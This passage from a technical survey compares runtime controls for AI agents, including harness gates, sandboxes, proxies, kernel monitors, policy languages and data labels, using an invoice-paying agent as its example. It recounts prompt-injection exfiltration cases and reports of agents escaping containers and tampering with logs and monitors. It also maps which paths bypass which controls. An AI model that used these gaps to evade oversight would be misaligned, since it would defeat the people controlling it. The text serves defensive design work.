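Harness controls also do less than their names suggest. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested approval, cancellation and timeout functions in six widely used frameworks for building agents. Five of them can pause an action until a person approves it, but in all five, other actions that the model had proposed in the same step were not held back. If the bookkeeping agent proposed a payment and an email announcing it, the email could go out while the clerk was still deciding whether to approve the payment.

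This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs with real models in control. On a more realistic set of customer-service tasks, the models made their changes one at a time, so the flaw did not appear. Khan then built an external gate that holds every outside effect until someone decides whether to allow it. The gate stopped all the violations he had measured and added about a millisecond per write. This result depends on every effect going through the gate.

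A check on tool calls can also miss what happens after a call. If the agent writes a script in one step and runs it in the next, the harness may receive only a request to run a file. In the test where the kernel-based system by Zheng and colleagues detected 77.2% of violations, three methods that check tool calls detected 34% to 40%. The difference came from actions inside scripts and other programs, as all the methods did about equally well when the agent broke a rule directly.

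### Isolated machines and filtered networks

An isolated environment limits what the agent can reach, whichever program it uses. A container gives a program its own view of files and processes but shares the host's kernel. *Tracekit Box* (2026) notes that a kernel bug therefore affects every container on the machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel. A micro-VM is a stripped-down virtual machine that starts quickly enough for each job to have a fresh one.

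*SideKernel* (2026) describes the difference by what an attacker would have to break. To reach the host from a micro-VM, an agent must escape the software that runs the virtual machine. The paper adds that a comparison with sandboxes built into an operating system is harder, because the result depends on the threat and the quality of the implementation. *Sandlock* (2026) argues that containers and micro-VMs have too much setup overhead for a script that runs for 50 milliseconds. Processing an invoice takes much longer, so the company can accept the overhead of a virtual machine.

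The isolated machine usually has a single network exit, a proxy that forwards traffic only to approved addresses. The proxy can also hold the credentials. In *Tracekit Box*, the machine contains a placeholder for each key, and the proxy replaces it with the real key only in requests to the exact host that needs it.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a May 2026 engineering post, gives evidence for filtering of this kind. In an internal exercise, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a malicious prompt, and the agent sent out the employee's cloud credentials in 24 of 25 attempts. A filter that looks for departures from the user's wishes had none to detect, because the user had typed the instructions. Anthropic concludes that only limits on network and file access would have worked.

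Those limits failed in another case, when a planted file led Anthropic's Cowork agent to upload a user's documents to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Cowork needs access to Anthropic's address to work. Anthropic now treats approving an address as giving permission to use everything the service there offers, and its proxy accepts only requests that carry the machine's own session token. According to the post, standard isolation software had held up well across Anthropic's products, but the proxy its engineers had written themselves failed.

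Isolation also keeps out a company's own security software. Anthropic's business customers found that their monitoring tools could not inspect the virtual machine. They can export event logs afterwards, but these do not replace live monitoring.

### The operating-system kernel

Programs must go through the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network, so a check there covers scripts and background processes as well as tool calls. The system by Zheng and colleagues loads its main rules before the agent starts, and the agent can add stricter rules for itself but can't weaken the existing ones. With 32 rules loaded, the system slowed a replay of an agent's work by 1.9% and a demanding software build by 6.5%.

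Some of the unsafe tasks in the safety test got past the rules because the harm lay in the wording of a message or the contents of a file, which the system doesn't examine. Others took effect inside a service, where the system had no hook, for example by changing a database.

A bare refusal from the kernel also gives the agent very little information. Without an explanation, the agent complied after only 31.4% of detected violations, compared with 97.7% when the system named the rule and suggested an alternative. The company can explain rules that the agent is allowed to know while withholding facts from the ledger, which is consistent with the earlier advice to hide the reason when a payment fails for lack of funds.

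### Measuring what each position covers

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, compared these positions systematically. They listed 15 paths by which a model's decision can take effect:

- **Inside the harness:** a tool that changes only memory, and direct operations on files or the network.
- **Other programs:** a program that runs during a tool call, and one that keeps running afterwards.
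- **Network:** a direct connection, and a connection through a local helper program.
- **Tool servers:** calls over the web protocol HTTP, through a pipe to a local program, through another local channel, and from inside another tool.
- **Handing work on:** delegation to another agent, and a job left with a scheduler.
- **Outside normal tool calls:** effects that the harness produces from the model's text without a tool call, protocol requests other than tool calls, and requests that a tool server sends back to the harness.

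The researchers developed the list in discussion with two AI models, and it may not be complete. They then worked out which paths each of eight designs would check. The table leaves out cases that depend on how a company sets up the design.

| Design | Paths checked | What the control can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | Nothing |
| Gateway for HTTP tools | 1 | Contents of the tool request |
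| The same gateway, with direct network access blocked | 1, plus 1 blocked | Contents of the tool request |
| The same, with local tools also sent through the gateway | 3, plus 1 blocked | Contents of the tool request |
| The harness's own permissions | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Harness permissions plus a gateway | 5 | Both of the above |
| Rule engine inside the agent's process | 5 | Argument values |
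| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

Five paths bypass every design except the kernel one: direct operations by the harness, connections through a local helper, jobs left with a scheduler, programs that outlive their tool call, and requests from a tool server back to the harness. Combining the other designs doesn't cover these paths. A kernel control catches a scheduled job only if it monitors the program that eventually runs the job, and it can't observe a tool that changes only the harness's memory.

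To test this analysis, Toyoda and colleagues ran a fixed set of 15 actions under each design. The number matches the number of paths by coincidence. The harness replayed the actions from a script, without a model, so every run was the same. A separate sensor in the host's kernel recorded what happened, and the researchers checked each control's log against that record. They counted an action as denied only if the control logged a refusal and the sensor recorded no trace of the effect. Before each run, they also sent one forbidden action to make sure the control was working, since a gate that hasn't finished starting would look like one with poor coverage.

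The results matched the analysis for the kinds of action tested. Harness permissions and a gateway together checked all seven tool calls, but the other eight actions took effect without any check. The kernel control, Zheng and colleagues' system, checked seven of those eight, allowing six and denying one. It missed the remaining action and all seven tool calls. A kernel control can in principle check tool calls, but this product had no hook for them. The two runs together cover 14 of the 15 actions, although nobody tested the two arrangements in combination.

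The 15 actions used only four of the 15 paths: direct operations by the harness, direct network connections, HTTP tool calls and calls through a pipe. The experiment therefore confirmed only one of the five paths that escape the other designs, and the claim about the other four rests on analysis. An action counts as "checked" even if the control decides wrongly, so a gateway that approves every payment would still count as checking them. The sensor records no message contents, picks up unrelated programs on the same machine, and needs the other logs to link an event to a particular tool call.

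### Coverage against meaning

When the agent pays a supplier €9,500, the gateway can read the supplier, the amount and the currency. The kernel records that a program sent some data, probably encrypted, to the payment server. A kernel rule can block the agent's access to that server, but it can't apply a daily limit. The gateway can apply the limit but can't detect payments that take another route.

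Singh and Srinivasa (2026), in *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, tested what happens when a company places checks at more than one position. A strict sandbox without network access prevented all the harm they measured, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 harmless runs in one set and 12 of 24 in another, because some tasks required an upload. They then let a program outside the sandbox send requests to approved services on the agent's behalf. This made the harmless uploads work again, but it also let through attacks that hid a secret in an upload to the same service, because the program checked where each request was going but not what it contained.

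A stricter check on an upload's exact contents blocked both attack runs, but it also rejected two harmless reports with slightly different formatting. After the researchers made the check ignore such differences, it accepted both reports and still blocked the attacks. The experiments were small and used a single model, but they support the use of a standard form in the third draft of the personal-data rule.

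If the controls on the network, identities, machines and data each decide separately whether to allow an agent's action, each decides with only part of the information. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes that one component make the decision with the full context and that these controls carry it out. An action goes ahead only if every relevant control has carried out its part of the decision. Tallam tested the decision-making component, but not a complete system with a live agent.

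### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

A monitor that the agent can alter protects the company only while the agent behaves. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites incidents in which agents escaped containers and virtual machines, and audits that found agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs. It compares three arrangements. In ordinary sandboxing, the host's software separates the agent from its monitor, so an agent that takes over the host controls both. Putting the agent and the monitor together in one protected virtual machine keeps the host out but leaves the monitor exposed to the agent. *Airlock*'s own design gives each its own virtual machine, which the processor's hardware isolates from the other and from the host. The agent's machine can reach files and the network only through the monitor's machine.

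The rules on files and network access still hold if the agent takes over its entire machine, including the kernel. The monitor also opens a new encrypted web connection only after recording it in an outside log that nobody can edit. In tests, file access and short messages slowed by less than 15%, but network capacity fell by half or more. These figures are approximate because the researchers used a development board to emulate necessary features that no commercial processor had yet. The design doesn't stop an agent from misusing a service that the rules allow.

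*Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) measured how much isolation adds to a good checking program. In Commey's system, a broker carries out a coding agent's file, program and network requests, and a kernel sandbox blocks any other route. The broker identifies the exact object a request refers to before deciding, and then acts only on that object, because a name can come to refer to something else between the check and the action. In the invoice case, the gate should approve a payment to a specific account number and pay that account, rather than approve a supplier's name and let another program look up the account later. Each approval in Commey's system also applies to one exact object and works only once.

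Commey ran 74 scripted attacks against several arrangements, on the assumption that the attacker already controlled the agent.

| Arrangement | Attacks that succeeded | Held for a person to review |
|---|---|---|
| List of permitted tools and commands | 66 | 0 |
| The same list, with a sandbox around commands | 56 | 0 |
| Broker, agent not isolated | 12 | 13 |
| Broker, agent isolated | 2 | 14 |

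Ten of the attacks acted directly instead of going through the broker. Isolating the agent stopped all ten, which succeeded without isolation. The two attacks that succeeded against the full system sent data to an approved address.

The full system completed 43 of 46 harmless operations and 4 of 7 longer workflows, while the simpler arrangements completed all of them. The broker without isolation had the same scores as the full system, so isolating the agent did not further reduce the work completed. Each request took about four milliseconds longer. Commey found eight flaws in his own system while building the tests, which suggests that a company writing its own broker should expect flaws too.

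### Placing the checks for the invoice agent

The company should require the bookkeeping firm to run its harness in a virtual machine on the company's hardware. The company can then divide the work as follows:

| Position | What it enforces | Who could alter it | What still gets past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway to the payment system | Approved supplier, account on file, daily total, withdrawn access | The company's payment administrators | Payments by any other route |
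| Mail server | Approved recipients, withdrawn access | The company's mail administrators | What an email reveals to an approved recipient |
| Network exit of the virtual machine | Connections only to the gateway, the mail server and the model provider | The company's network staff | Anything the agent puts in its prompts |
| Kernel of the virtual machine | Which programs run and which files they open | The company, or an agent that takes over the machine | The meaning of payments and messages |
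| Harness | Nothing the company relies on | The bookkeeping firm | – |

The payment system should accept drafts only from the gateway, and payments should wait if the gateway is down. The clerk's release should go through the same gateway, because a supplier's approval or the agent's access may have changed since the agent prepared the draft. The kernel rules are a second line of defence that can stop the agent from starting unexpected programs, but the payment limit doesn't depend on them.

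Several paths need separate attention. The virtual machine should contain no saved bank logins. If the company deletes the machine after each invoice, background programs and scheduled jobs disappear with it. The company also runs the tool servers, so it can disable their requests back to the harness.

The connection to the model provider has to stay open, and every invoice the agent reads goes through it. The company can have the proxy accept only requests that use the company's own account with the provider, which prevents uploads to another account. Unless the company runs a model itself, it can't stop the provider from receiving what the agent reads. The bookkeeping firm may also still have its own access to the company's bank from when its staff paid the invoices by hand. None of these checks would cover a payment made that way, so the company has to ask the bank to cancel that access.

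## Rules that judge one action at a time

The gateway in front of the payment system has to decide whether to allow each payment the agent proposes. The simplest rules depend only on the proposed payment and facts the gateway can look up, such as the list of approved suppliers, and not on what the agent did earlier.

### From proposed call to verdict

Suppose the agent proposes to prepare a payment of €4,300 to supplier S-204. The harness sends the gateway a request with the tool's name and a value for each argument. The gateway first parses the request, which includes checking that the amount is a number. It should refuse anything it can't parse. If the amount arrives as the text "4.300", one program may read it as 4,300 and another as 4.3, so the gateway could approve a different sum from the one the bank pays.

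The gateway then selects the rules that apply to this tool and checks the call's values against their conditions. A condition may compare numbers, test whether a value is in a list or match a pattern in text. If a condition depends on a fact outside the request, such as whether a supplier is approved, the gateway should take that fact from the company's records, never from the agent.

Rules can disagree. One may allow payments to approved suppliers while another forbids payments to a supplier under investigation. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, let every prohibition override every permission, and block any call that no rule allows:

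*c* goes ahead ⇔ no "forbid" rule matches *c*, and at least one "allow" rule does

With this method, the order of the rules does not affect the result. Many firewalls instead apply the first rule that matches, so an administrator who moves one line can accidentally allow traffic that was meant to be blocked.

The last step is the verdict. The gateway can pass the call on unchanged, block it and return the reason to the agent, replace it with another action such as saving a draft, or hold it for a person to decide.

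Companies can already write rules like these in general policy languages such as Cedar and Rego. Cedar resolves conflicts the same way as Progent. A Cedar request identifies who wants to take which action on which resource, and can include other facts, such as the amount of a payment. In Rego, the policy writer decides how rules combine, which gives more control but also more opportunities for mistakes. Shi and colleagues consider existing policy languages unsuited to agents because an agent's permissions need to change during a task. But a company's own software could issue a new Cedar policy for each invoice, so their objection is mostly about who updates the rules.

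The language a policy is written in may matter less than the facts the checker receives. Ravindran and Deochake wrote the same policy for tool calls as logical rules, as ordinary code and as a prompt for a language model. With full information about the tools, each version classified all 20 test scenarios correctly. The test was easy, since Ravindran and Deochake had designed the scenarios and the rules together.

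### AgentSpec

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, proposed a small language in which each rule has three main parts. The trigger is an event, such as the agent being about to use a certain tool. The predicates are tests that must all be true for the rule to act. The enforcement is what happens next: the system ends the task, asks the user, makes the model reconsider, or carries out a preset action. In simplified form, the approved-supplier constraint would be:

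```
rule @approved_supplier
trigger  prepare_payment
check    !is_approved_supplier
enforce  user_inspection
end
```

The exclamation mark means "not", so this rule has a clerk inspect any payment to an unapproved supplier. A programmer has to write `is_approved_supplier` separately, and a mistake in it would make the rule work incorrectly even though the rule itself looks correct. Using `stop` instead of `user_inspection` would end the agent's whole task, so the agent would not send any remaining emails. AgentSpec permits every action that triggers no rule.

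Wang and colleagues tested the language in three settings. First, they gave a coding agent 750 risky requests, 30 for each of 25 kinds of risk, such as copying sensitive files. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs (79%). The paper reports over 90%, which matches these counts only if we leave out two kinds of risk where the agent's code lacked the flaw it had been told to include. On inspection, the researchers judged 58 of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. The test included no ordinary coding tasks, so it doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt normal work.

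The second test used an agent that controls a household robot. Without rules, it carried out between 0% and 79% of dangerous instructions, depending on the type of hazard. With rules, it carried out none. Its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. A single rule, which let the robot pour liquid only onto things on a list of what may get wet, covered 96 dangerous cases.

In the third test, a self-driving system with these rules obeyed traffic laws in all eight scenarios where it had previously broken them. Some of the rules adjusted the car's behaviour instead of stopping it. For example, one changed the following and overtaking distances when another vehicle was less than ten metres ahead. Evaluating the predicates took under three milliseconds on average for the coding and household agents. In all three settings, the rules addressed dangers that people had already described, so the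 results provide little evidence about unforeseen ones.

*Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) later tested AgentSpec on simulated customer service for an airline and a retailer. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each model completed without breaking any of the company's rules.

| Model | Airline, no enforcement | Airline, AgentSpec | Retail, no enforcement | Retail, AgentSpec |
|---|---|---|---|---|
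| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.0 | 50.0 | 20.2 | 19.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 28.0 | 36.0 | 34.2 | 32.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0 | 26.0 | 31.6 | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 46.5 | 37.7 |

Each model attempted each task once, and one airline task is worth two percentage points, so the smaller differences may be chance. Still, AgentSpec helped three of the four models on airline tasks and none on retail tasks. It also missed some violations. With Opus 4.6 on the airline tasks, it reduced violations from 11 to 7.

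He et al. argue that blocking an action can leave an agent with no way to finish its task. In their system, the model writes a plan in advance, software checks the plan against the rules, and the agent sees the remaining steps whenever the monitor blocks a call. Opus 4.6 completed 88.0% of the airline tasks and 90.4% of the retail tasks with this system, with no violations. However, the researchers counted violations using the same formal rules that their monitor enforced, and they corrected some of those rules while auditing the results. Each customer-service task also cost roughly two to seven times as much as with AgentSpec, because the model wrote a new plan at every turn of the conversation.

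### Progent

Progent's rules allow or forbid calls to a named tool, with conditions on the arguments. Each rule can include a fallback for a blocked call, which ends the run, asks the user, or returns a message so that the agent can try something else. The company could write the approved-supplier constraint as a fixed rule that applies to every task:

```
forbid prepare_payment when not (supplier in APPROVED)
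fallback return "Supplier not approved. Pass this invoice to a clerk."
```

Each invoice would then get its own permission:

```
allow prepare_payment when supplier == "S-204" and amount <= 4300
```

It is important to write the fixed rule as a prohibition, because Progent checks the fixed rules first and consults the task's rules only if no fixed rule matches. If the fixed rule only allowed payments to approved suppliers, a payment to anyone else would match no fixed rule, and a badly written task rule could still let it through. A payment to the wrong approved supplier would also go ahead, because the fixed rule would allow it before Progent checked the task rule that limits payments to the current invoice.

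A language model writes the task's rules from the user's request, and may propose changes as the agent learns more. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P′* takes effect automatically only when

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An automatic solver checks this condition. If the new policy allows even one call that the old one didn't, the change needs approval. Suppose white text on an invoice leads the model to propose a rule for paying a second approved supplier. The fixed prohibition wouldn't stop that payment, but the solver would detect the wider permission, whatever the text said. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) had warned that planted text could make Progent's updates relax the rules. The approval step addresses this risk if the approver is careful.

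Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o to measure how often prompt injection succeeded on two benchmarks. On AgentDojo, where agents handle banking, workplace messages, travel and office work, the rate fell from 39.9% without a defence to 1.0% with Progent. On ASB, which has ten other scenarios, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. In most of the remaining failures on ASB, the attacker's tool had a name and description much like those of a legitimate one. Rules written by hand stopped these attacks too.

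To imitate a careless user, these tests automatically approved every update that widened the policy, so they didn't measure the benefit of the approval step. Much of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before the agent had read any outside text. With updates switched off, 2.5% of attacks on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the proposed updates widened the agent's permissions, so a person could realistically review them. In an outside test with a weaker, openly available model, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that about 2% to 4% of attacks succeeded against Progent. An attack tailored to Progent did no better on average than a standard one.

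### When blocking an action helps the agent succeed

The household robot completed slightly fewer safe tasks under AgentSpec, which is the usual objection to blocking. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) found a case where blocking helped an agent complete more tasks. They used airline tasks from the same family of benchmarks that He and colleagues used. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, even if the written policy forbids it. In 78% of the tasks that GPT-4o mini failed, the database ended up wrong although no tool had reported an error. For example, the agent might cancel a booking that the customer had no right to cancel, without being told that this was a mistake.

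The researchers added four checks, written in ordinary code, that compared each proposed change with the booking records. The success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs, and from 30.8% to 43.1% when they repeated the experiment with 750 runs. The share of tasks that the agent solved on all five attempts rose from 8% to 26%. Most of the improvement came from the 26 tasks in which a check blocked a change, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The difference on the other 24 tasks could be due to chance.

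The cancellation check made nearly all the correct blocks. All 161 of its blocks were correct, compared with only 2 of the baggage check's 42. The cancellation check was especially useful when a customer lied to get a cancellation, because it relied on the booking record rather than on what the customer said.

The benefit disappeared when the tools already refused forbidden requests. Many tools in the retail version of the benchmark do this, so the agent sees an error and can try something else. Success there was 62.5% without the added checks and 57.8% with them. That difference could be chance, although a bug in one check also blocked corrected requests that the tool would have accepted. Some agents also fail to recover after a block. In one airline task, the agent kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times.

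Newer models may benefit too, but the evidence is weaker. Reddy and colleagues ran their GPT-5.2 experiment only once, and success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. *Think Before You Act* (2026) tested code checks combined with a judge on airline tasks, using six models. The share of tasks solved in all three runs rose for four models and fell for two.

The same paper tested whether agents improve only because a block gives them a second chance. For GPT-4.1, code checks alone raised success from 50% to 68% in a single trial, while sending back every change once, right or wrong, left it at 50%. For gpt-oss-120b, sending back changes at random helped as much as the full system. The full system also can't enforce a constraint, because after two revisions it lets the agent's next proposal through unchecked.

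A check can fail because it lacks the right facts. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 airline and retail conversations and found that gates did not significantly reduce forbidden changes to the database. The summary of evidence given to the gates omitted the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity, so the gates rejected valid requests. This omission probably explains the result. These gates relied on a language model, but ordinary code could fail for the same reason.

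The bookkeeping agent would therefore gain most from checks that catch mistakes the payment system would otherwise accept, such as a draft for more than the purchase order. If a check itself crashes, the payment gateway should refuse the call and alert someone. The company shouldn't follow Reddy and colleagues here. Their checks allowed the call after a crash, which avoided extra false blocks in an experiment.

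### Permitted lists and forbidden lists

A list of forbidden actions has to cover every way of causing the same harm. Such lists work badly for computer commands because people can rewrite a command in so many ways. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* cites a study that found between 69.0% and 98.6% of 1,709 real lists fragile, depending on the type of bypass. A list of permitted actions only has to cover what the job needs. For payments, the company can use its existing supplier file as that list.

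A list of permitted tools gives little protection if it doesn't restrict their arguments, and most of Commey's attacks got past such a list. Shi and colleagues compared Progent with a defence that removed the tools a task didn't need but ignored arguments. That defence stopped fewer attacks and prevented more legitimate work, because it had to allow or remove each tool entirely.

Allowlists also need rewriting for each new set of tools. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested AgentSpec rules that contained lists of authorised recipients and other entities. The rules caught nearly every forbidden action in the setting they were written for and almost none in the others, which had different tools and entities. The *Agent-Sentry* (2026) researchers had to write the policies themselves to test Progent on three more agents.

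The company can combine the two kinds of list. It should permit only specific suppliers and email addresses, and use prohibitions for exceptions, such as an approved supplier under investigation. Since a prohibition overrides any permission, a clerk can suspend that supplier without finding and editing every rule that mentions it.

### What these rules miss

Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task requires from Progent's scope. One example is text that persuades an agent to favour one valid option over another. A supplier could plant text that makes the bookkeeping agent prepare its payments first and leave other suppliers waiting, and each payment would pass every check. Progent also doesn't control what the agent writes in its answers to the user, since an answer isn't a tool call.

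Other violations depend on earlier actions. Suppose the agent pays an invoice on Monday, the supplier sends a reminder on Thursday with the same invoice attached, and the agent pays it again. The second payment goes to an approved supplier, for the right amount, to the account on file, and nothing in the call distinguishes it from the first payment. The gateway could catch the duplicate by keeping a list of paid invoices, but it would then be using a record of past actions, as it must to enforce the daily cap.

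Rules that judge one action at a time can also miss violations of a required order of steps. *VIGIL* describes a driving system in which one program estimates the camera's motion and another uses the estimate to find moving objects. The rules require the estimate to be checked before anything uses it. If the agent skips that check, every call it makes still looks normal. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL caught 95.8% of violations, and 89.6% of its alarms were correct. Its F1 score was 15.8 points higher than the best competing method's in a comparison that included AgentSpec and Progent.

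A rule based only on the call also cannot distinguish between sources of the agent's information. The sentence "We can pay you on the 3rd" is the same whether the agent took the date from the invoice or worked it out from the confidential ledger.

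## Rules that depend on history and on where data came from

Suppose the bookkeeping agent proposes three payments to one supplier on the same day, for €6,000, €3,500 and €1,000. Each is below the €10,000 daily cap, so a gateway that checks payments one at a time allows all three, and the supplier receives €10,500. Enforcing the cap requires a stateful rule, one whose result depends on earlier actions as well as the current one.

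### Keeping a running total

The gateway keeps one total for each supplier and day, and updates it only when it allows a payment.

| Proposed payment | Total before | Test | Verdict | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €6,000 | €0 | 6,000 ≤ 10,000 | Allow | €6,000 |
| €3,500 | €6,000 | 9,500 ≤ 10,000 | Allow | €9,500 |
| €1,000 | €9,500 | 10,500 > 10,000 | Block | €9,500 |

A blocked payment does not count toward the total, so the supplier could still receive €500 that day. If a clerk releases a blocked payment, the gateway should count it on the day of release.

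The gateway also has to test and update the total in one indivisible step. Otherwise, if two payments of €3,500 arrive together when the total is €6,000, the gateway may test both against the old total and allow both, so the supplier receives €13,000. *Agent Control Protocol* describes this weakness in a comparison with Open Policy Agent, the program that evaluates Rego rules. Given only the current request, Open Policy Agent allowed ten identical transfers in a row. When the calling program supplied a count of earlier requests, Open Policy Agent refused transfers once the count reached the limit. But the calling program had to maintain the count, and nothing guaranteed that the count was updated in the same step as each decision. The company can get that guarantee by storing the totals in a database and running the test and update as a single transaction.

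### Five hundred permitted requests

*Agent Control Protocol* uses history more broadly, to limit repetition of any kind. It gives each request a risk score, approves requests that score below 40, sends those from 40 to 69 to a person, and denies any that score higher. In one simulation, an agent made the same transfer request 500 times, which scores 35 by itself. The stateful engine added 15 points from the third identical request within five minutes, and another 20 once the agent had made more than ten requests within a minute. Three denials started a cooldown that blocked every request. A memoryless engine used the same scoring with every count fixed at zero.

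| Requests | Score with history | Stateful engine | Memoryless engine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 35 | Approved | Approved |
| 3–10 | 50 | Sent to a person | Approved |
| 11–13 | 70 or more | Denied | Approved |
| 14–500 | – | Blocked by the cooldown | Approved |

The stateful engine therefore let only 2 of the 500 requests run without a person's approval. Much of that result came from giving all the requests the same timestamp, which meant that old requests never dropped out of the counts and the cooldown never ended. A real agent could wait and start again. The simulation also had no legitimate batch work to compare with the repeated requests. A bookkeeping agent that paid a month's invoices from one account in five minutes would need a person's approval from the third payment on.

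Another of the protocol's experiments produced a clear false denial. A transfer involving a sensitive resource normally scored 50 and went to a person. But when the same agent had just read public data 11 times, the engine counted all the agent's requests together, added 20 points for the reads and denied the transfer. An engine that keeps no history can't make this mistake. A later version of the protocol counts requests separately for each combination of agent, type of action and resource. With this change, the transfer scored 50 again, and the engine still denied an agent that repeated one request 11 times.

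Separate counts make it easier to evade the limit. An agent can spread its requests over many resources and stay below the rate limit on each one. Several agents can also divide the requests among themselves. When five agents made transfers on one shared resource, each got two approvals, so ten transfers went through. For the daily cap, the company should keep one total per supplier that covers every agent and all of the supplier's bank accounts.

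### Drifting away from the task

An agent can also exceed its authority without repeating an action. *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an office assistant with access to a user's calendar, email and messages. (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way to connect agents to tools.) The user asks it to find free meeting slots from her calendar, without reading her email or contacting anyone. The assistant reads the calendar, searches her email for context, infers a conflict and sends a message to reschedule a meeting. Every tool accepts its call, but the sequence goes well beyond what she authorised.

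The checker starts with the grant for the task and, for each step it accepts, records what later steps may build on. A new call must be no more permissive than the step it continues from, and it may use a resource only if the grant covers that resource or an accepted step produced it. A document's mention of an email thread does not by itself give the agent the right to open the thread. The checker records nothing from blocked calls that later calls could build on.

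On 1,008 test workflows that contained a violation, the checker missed none, while the strongest alternative missed 509. The perfect score was expected, because the researchers had built these workflows around the kinds of drift that their rules address. In a harder test, on a selected set of plans generated by a language model, the checker blocked 92.8% of the violations, compared with 68.8% for the best alternative. The prototype also blocks any step that draws on more than one earlier step, so it would stop the bookkeeping agent from preparing a payment based on both an invoice and a purchase order.

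### Labels that travel with data

None of these records can show whether the agent took the date in "We can pay you on the 3rd" from the invoice or from the confidential ledger. To find out, the company needs information-flow labels, which are marks on data that carry over to whatever the agent derives from it.

A labelling scheme needs an ordering and a way to combine labels. A simple ordering for secrecy is

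Public ⊑ Internal ⊑ Sensitive ⊑ Secret

where *a* ⊑ *b* means that *b* is at least as strict as *a*. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets their join, written ⊔, which is the least strict label that is at least as strict as both. Joining Public and Secret gives Secret.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) uses labels to answer two questions: who may observe the data, and which sources influenced it. The second question needs its own ordering, such as Trusted ⊑ Untrusted. Each piece of data then has a pair of labels, and the join works on each half separately. If the agent combines an internal but untrusted invoice with a secret but trusted ledger figure, the result is

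(Internal, Untrusted) ⊔ (Secret, Trusted) = (Secret, Untrusted)

The result is too secret to send to a supplier, and too unreliable to decide a payment.

Labels don't have to be ranked from least to most strict. With two suppliers, the agent may send each supplier's prices to that supplier but not to the other, so neither label is stricter. If each label lists the permitted readers, the join keeps only the readers on both lists, so a comparison of the two suppliers' prices has to stay inside the company.

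The hard part is determining which data influenced the agent's output. A tracker can record that the model received the ledger, but it can't determine which words of the next email depend on it. The cautious approach is to assume that everything the model writes depends on everything it has read. Once the model has read the ledger, even a request for a supplier's new phone number counts as secret. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this label explosion, because eventually every piece of data carries every label and the labels no longer distinguish one piece from another.

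*Kairos* uses a less cautious method. It checks whether values in an outgoing message, such as names or account numbers, match values from trusted or sensitive sources. This causes fewer false alarms, but it misses secrets that the agent has reworded. Even this method can reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. On the AgentDojo benchmark without attacks, an undefended agent completed 82.7% of tasks, while an agent under a strict version of *Kairos*, which refused every action that its rules couldn't clear, completed 42.7%.

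Labels can't show exactly what a secret influenced, because that would require comparing runs with different secrets. Rules based on labels therefore block some data that the secret may not have influenced, and still miss leaks when an observer can infer something about the secret from what the agent doesn't say.

For the agent to remain useful, somebody must be able to relax a label, which is called declassification. For example, a clerk might approve a payment date that the agent worked out from the ledger, and the agent is then allowed to tell the supplier. The survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) lists principled policies for safe declassification among the open problems.

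### The same upload, allowed and then refused

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026), a system from Google DeepMind, applies labels to agents that can run any command on a computer. In the paper's example, an agent may read a sensitive inventory of a company's servers and upload status reports to the code-hosting site GitHub, but must not upload the inventory. The agent runs three commands.

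| Command | Report's label before | Verdict | Report's label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload the report | Public | Allow | Public |
| Copy the inventory over the report | Public | Allow | Sensitive |
| Upload the report | Sensitive | Refuse | Sensitive |

The two upload commands have identical text, so a rule based only on that text would have to allow both or refuse both.

Tether keeps a label σ(*f*) for each file *f* and a label *T* for the agent's context, which is the text the model has read. Leaving out the labels on folders, the main updates are:

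- **Reading *f*:** *T* becomes *T* ⊔ σ(*f*).
- **Writing to *f*:** σ(*f*) becomes σ(*f*) ⊔ *T*.
- **Copying *f* to *g*:** σ(*g*) becomes σ(*f*).

Copying a file doesn't change *T*, because the contents don't enter the model's input. An agent can therefore copy a secret file and still upload public reports afterwards. If the agent reads the secret file, *T* rises, and the rules on uploads depend on *T*.

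The label also persists through intermediate copies. If the agent copies the inventory to a temporary file and then copies that file over the report, Tether still blocks the upload. A report copied from a public template remains public.

Sistla and colleagues compare this with Dogwood, an Amazon rule language that works from a log of the agent's past actions and keeps no labels on files. A Dogwood rule can refuse an upload after one copy, but two copies in a row need a second rule. If there are *m* ways to copy data, covering every chain of up to *k* copies takes

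*m* + *m*² + … + *m*<sup>*k*</sup>

patterns. Three ways of copying and chains of up to three copies already require 39. The alternative is to forbid uploading any file written after the agent read the inventory, but that would also block the report copied from the public template. Dogwood's approach suits limits on how often something happens within a period, which Tether doesn't yet track. The company would need a running total for the daily cap and labels for the ledger.

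### Running a command before accepting its effects

Since a request to run a script doesn't reveal what the script will do, Tether runs each command on a trial basis:

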